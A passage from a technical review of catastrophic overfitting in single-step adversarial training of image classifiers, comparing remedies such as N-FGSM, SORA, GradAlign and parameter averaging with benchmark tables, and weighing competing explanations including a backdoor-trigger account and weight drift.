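| N-FGSM | 74.9% | 1.9% | 49.4% | 15.5% |
| AAER | 81.4% | 1.9% | 48.3% | 17.2% |
| SORA | 84.9% | 35.5% | 57.3% | 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues gave each rival the best settings from earlier work instead of tuning it for each dataset. This tests how well a method works on new images without a search for settings, which is fair for methods meant to save computation. They also searched for better settings for the rivals, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without performing significantly worse on other data.

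On PathMNIST, the full SORA method had 45.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Removing the adaptive maximum lowered accuracy to 17.2%, and clamping the step size lowered it to 34.1%. Using the same step for every pixel made almost no difference (45.4%).

The cosine similarity between the two gradients can also warn of the collapse. In one FGSM training run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD visibly diverged. The share of abnormal adversarial examples rose later, so a penalty on those examples has less time to take effect.

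### The remedies under the same test

The AutoAttack figures for N-FGSM and SORA come from different training runs, so they don't rank the methods. *FastAT Benchmark* gives a fairer comparison, although it doesn't include SORA. Every method trains the same 18-layer network for 100 passes through CIFAR-10, with three runs each and a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
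| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Kim, Lee and Lee's step search | 84.8% | 38.3% | 35 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 77.7% | 47.4% | 31 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |

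LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on an image and on perturbed versions of it.

Plain FGSM scores 37.3% here, not zero, because the benchmark replaces the network's parameters with a running average of their past values (weight averaging) and tests the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images, rather than the final one. A method that collapses halfway through training can therefore still get a respectable score. Scores with the random start vary widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points.

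*FastAT Benchmark* concludes that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but this depends on the PGD baseline used. Weight averaging raised PGD's accuracy by six points, and no single-step method in the benchmark beat the averaged version on CIFAR-10.

### Features in the images

Several explanations of the collapse focus on what the network learns to recognise. In 2022 Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues attributed it to non-robust features in the data, which are patterns that help to classify ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, the same method should collapse on some image collections and work on others. N-FGSM fits this prediction, with over 44% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 1.9% on PathMNIST at the same perturbation budget. But the collections differ in many other ways, so this is only weak support.

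Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps a network rule out birds and frogs, but it also raises the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. They argue that once the training loss is low, a network can reduce it further only by relying less on wheels and more on features unique to cars, and that this makes it less robust on new images.

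One study measured how similar the features behind different classes' scores were when a network classified adversarial examples. In a 200-pass training run, classes shared more features at pass 108, when robustness was highest, than at pass 70 or at the end.

That run shows robust overfitting, a slow decline in robustness on new images while robustness on the training images keeps improving. Catastrophic overfitting is sudden and affects both. The two can also occur separately. When de Jorge and colleagues trained N-FGSM for longer, accuracy under PGD declined from a best of 48.5% to 36.6% at the end, with no sudden collapse. Losing shared features may make a network less robust, but it doesn't explain why FGSM training fails within a few dozen batches.

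### A trigger in the perturbation

A backdoored model behaves normally unless an input contains a hidden pattern, called a trigger, that makes it output a label the attacker chose. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that FGSM's perturbations come to act as weak triggers for the correct label, so the network classifies attacked images partly by their perturbation, through a separate internal pathway. This resembles the original explanation of label leaking.

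They compared perturbations for different classes at a budget of 16/255. At pass 5, before the collapse, each class had a distinct distribution of perturbations. By pass 20, after the collapse, the distributions overlapped completely. They take this as evidence that the new pathway, rather than the content of the image, now determines the gradient.

The overlap is hard to reconcile with the theory, however, because a trigger that reveals the label has to differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues reply that the class-specific pattern is only a small part of the perturbation. To test this, they penalised perturbations that resembled the average for their class. Wong's method then finished training with 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, up from zero. This supports a role for class-specific patterns, but penalties unrelated to triggers, such as GradAlign, can also prevent the collapse.

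Treatments for backdoors also worked against the collapse. One pass of ordinary training on clean images could restore a collapsed network, although they report that the collapse tended to return. They also noticed that collapsed networks contain a few unusually large weights. A penalty on weights far from their layer's average kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with 15.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. N-FGSM reached 19.0% at that budget in de Jorge's tests, though with a different network and training schedule.

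Perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. This is evidence against a common trigger, which should make them more alike. But the network's predictions on the FGSM examples were more uniform, which fits the idea.

### Drift in the parameters

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked the model's parameters. In plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass through the data.

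Pan repeated the training and saved the network's current parameters and their running average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, the current network's accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Checkpoints every 25 batches showed that the main drop took about 75 batches.

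To test whether the training loss could have prevented this, Pan moved in small steps from the averaged parameters to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM attack at each step. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along the whole path. After the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its accuracy under PGD along the same path. Pan concludes that the loss does almost nothing to prevent the change, so random variation between batches can move the parameters out of the robust region. Averaging over many batches cancels much of that variation.

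A 7.5% change in loss may matter more than it sounds, because the runs used label smoothing, which spread 0.4 of the target probability over all the classes. If the spread was even, the lowest possible loss on CIFAR-10 is about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. At a loss near 2, a 7.5% change would cover about a sixth of that range, enough to push training in one direction.

Pan's other results also suggest that the drift in plain FGSM training isn't entirely random. By Pan's own account, a persistent bias in that training pulls the average along with the current parameters. Random drift fits better with methods that penalise differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

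#### Resetting to the average

Pan built a remedy on a method of that kind. After each pass, the remedy checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. If accuracy has fallen more than eight points below its best value, the remedy replaces the current parameters with their average. Training took 63 minutes, compared with about two hours for PGD training.

Without resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, with about 7.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. With resets, none of the four collapsed and their mean accuracy was 50.45%, though only one had needed a reset. In that run, a threshold of eight points led to 50.6% accuracy, but a threshold of ten delayed the reset by one pass. By then the average had deteriorated too, and the network finished with 7.9%.

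Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are also consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%. Resetting didn't fix plain FGSM training, which reached 38.3%, close to its benchmark score without resets.

The attack used to check for collapse also matters. During the collapse, accuracy rose to 86% under three-step PGD but plummeted under ten-step PGD. Three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point, so a very short iterative attack can miss the collapse just as FGSM does.

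### Where the explanations conflict

Most of these accounts describe different aspects of the same event. Epsilon overfitting describes the loss around an image, a trigger is what the network recognises there, and drift describes how training led to those parameters, so all three could be true of one network.

They disagree about whether training rewards the collapse. If a network learns to read the label from the perturbation, its training loss should fall. Tramèr's degenerate minimum explanation also assumes that distorted gradients lower the loss. But Pan found that the collapsed network's training loss was no lower than the averaged network's. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, however, accuracy under FGSM doubled at the moment of collapse, which suggests a considerable reward. Repeating Pan's measurement without label smoothing would help settle this.

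Researchers also disagree about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a small number of extreme weights form the harmful pathway. Pan restored the 20% of weight arrays that accounted for most of the change in a collapsed network, but accuracy under PGD rose only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. Pan therefore describes the damage as spread across the network. The two experiments used different budgets. Also, a penalty that stops extreme weights from forming could work even if removing them later does not.

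LIET's high scores suggest that label information contributes to the problem, as the trigger account predicts. But N-FGSM prevents the collapse on CIFAR-10 while still using the true labels, so hiding them isn't necessary.

### Single-step and multi-step training in 2026

PGD with several steps is still the standard way to train robust models. When the network and the data are the same, its advantage over the best single-step methods has almost disappeared. These are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet:

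| Data | Best single-step method in *FastAT Benchmark* | Pan's method | PGD with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.10% (NuAT) | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64% (LIET) | 27.15% | 26.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88% (LIET) | 20.47% | 19.77% |

Pan's method and PGD differ by 0.04, 0.25 and 0.70 points on the three datasets, and PGD leads only on CIFAR-10. Pan compared AutoAttack scores while tuning the penalty strengths separately for each dataset, which may explain part of the method's lead on the other two. The methods that need the least compute remain further behind PGD. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM trains 3.6 times as fast as PGD but is 2.7 points less robust.

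These results cover only small networks and one perturbation budget. De Jorge and colleagues found in their tests that the gap between ten-step PGD training and single-step methods widened as the budget grew. They suggest that a larger budget creates more places to search, which gives multi-step attacks a bigger advantage.

Public rankings don't isolate the effect of the training attack. *FastAT Benchmark* notes that the leading RobustBench models differ in architecture and training schedule, and increasingly rely on hundreds of millions of synthetic images. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests reached 59.5% under AutoAttack, nine points above any network in the table. Differences in the network and training data can evidently affect robustness far more than the choice between PGD and the best single-step methods now does.
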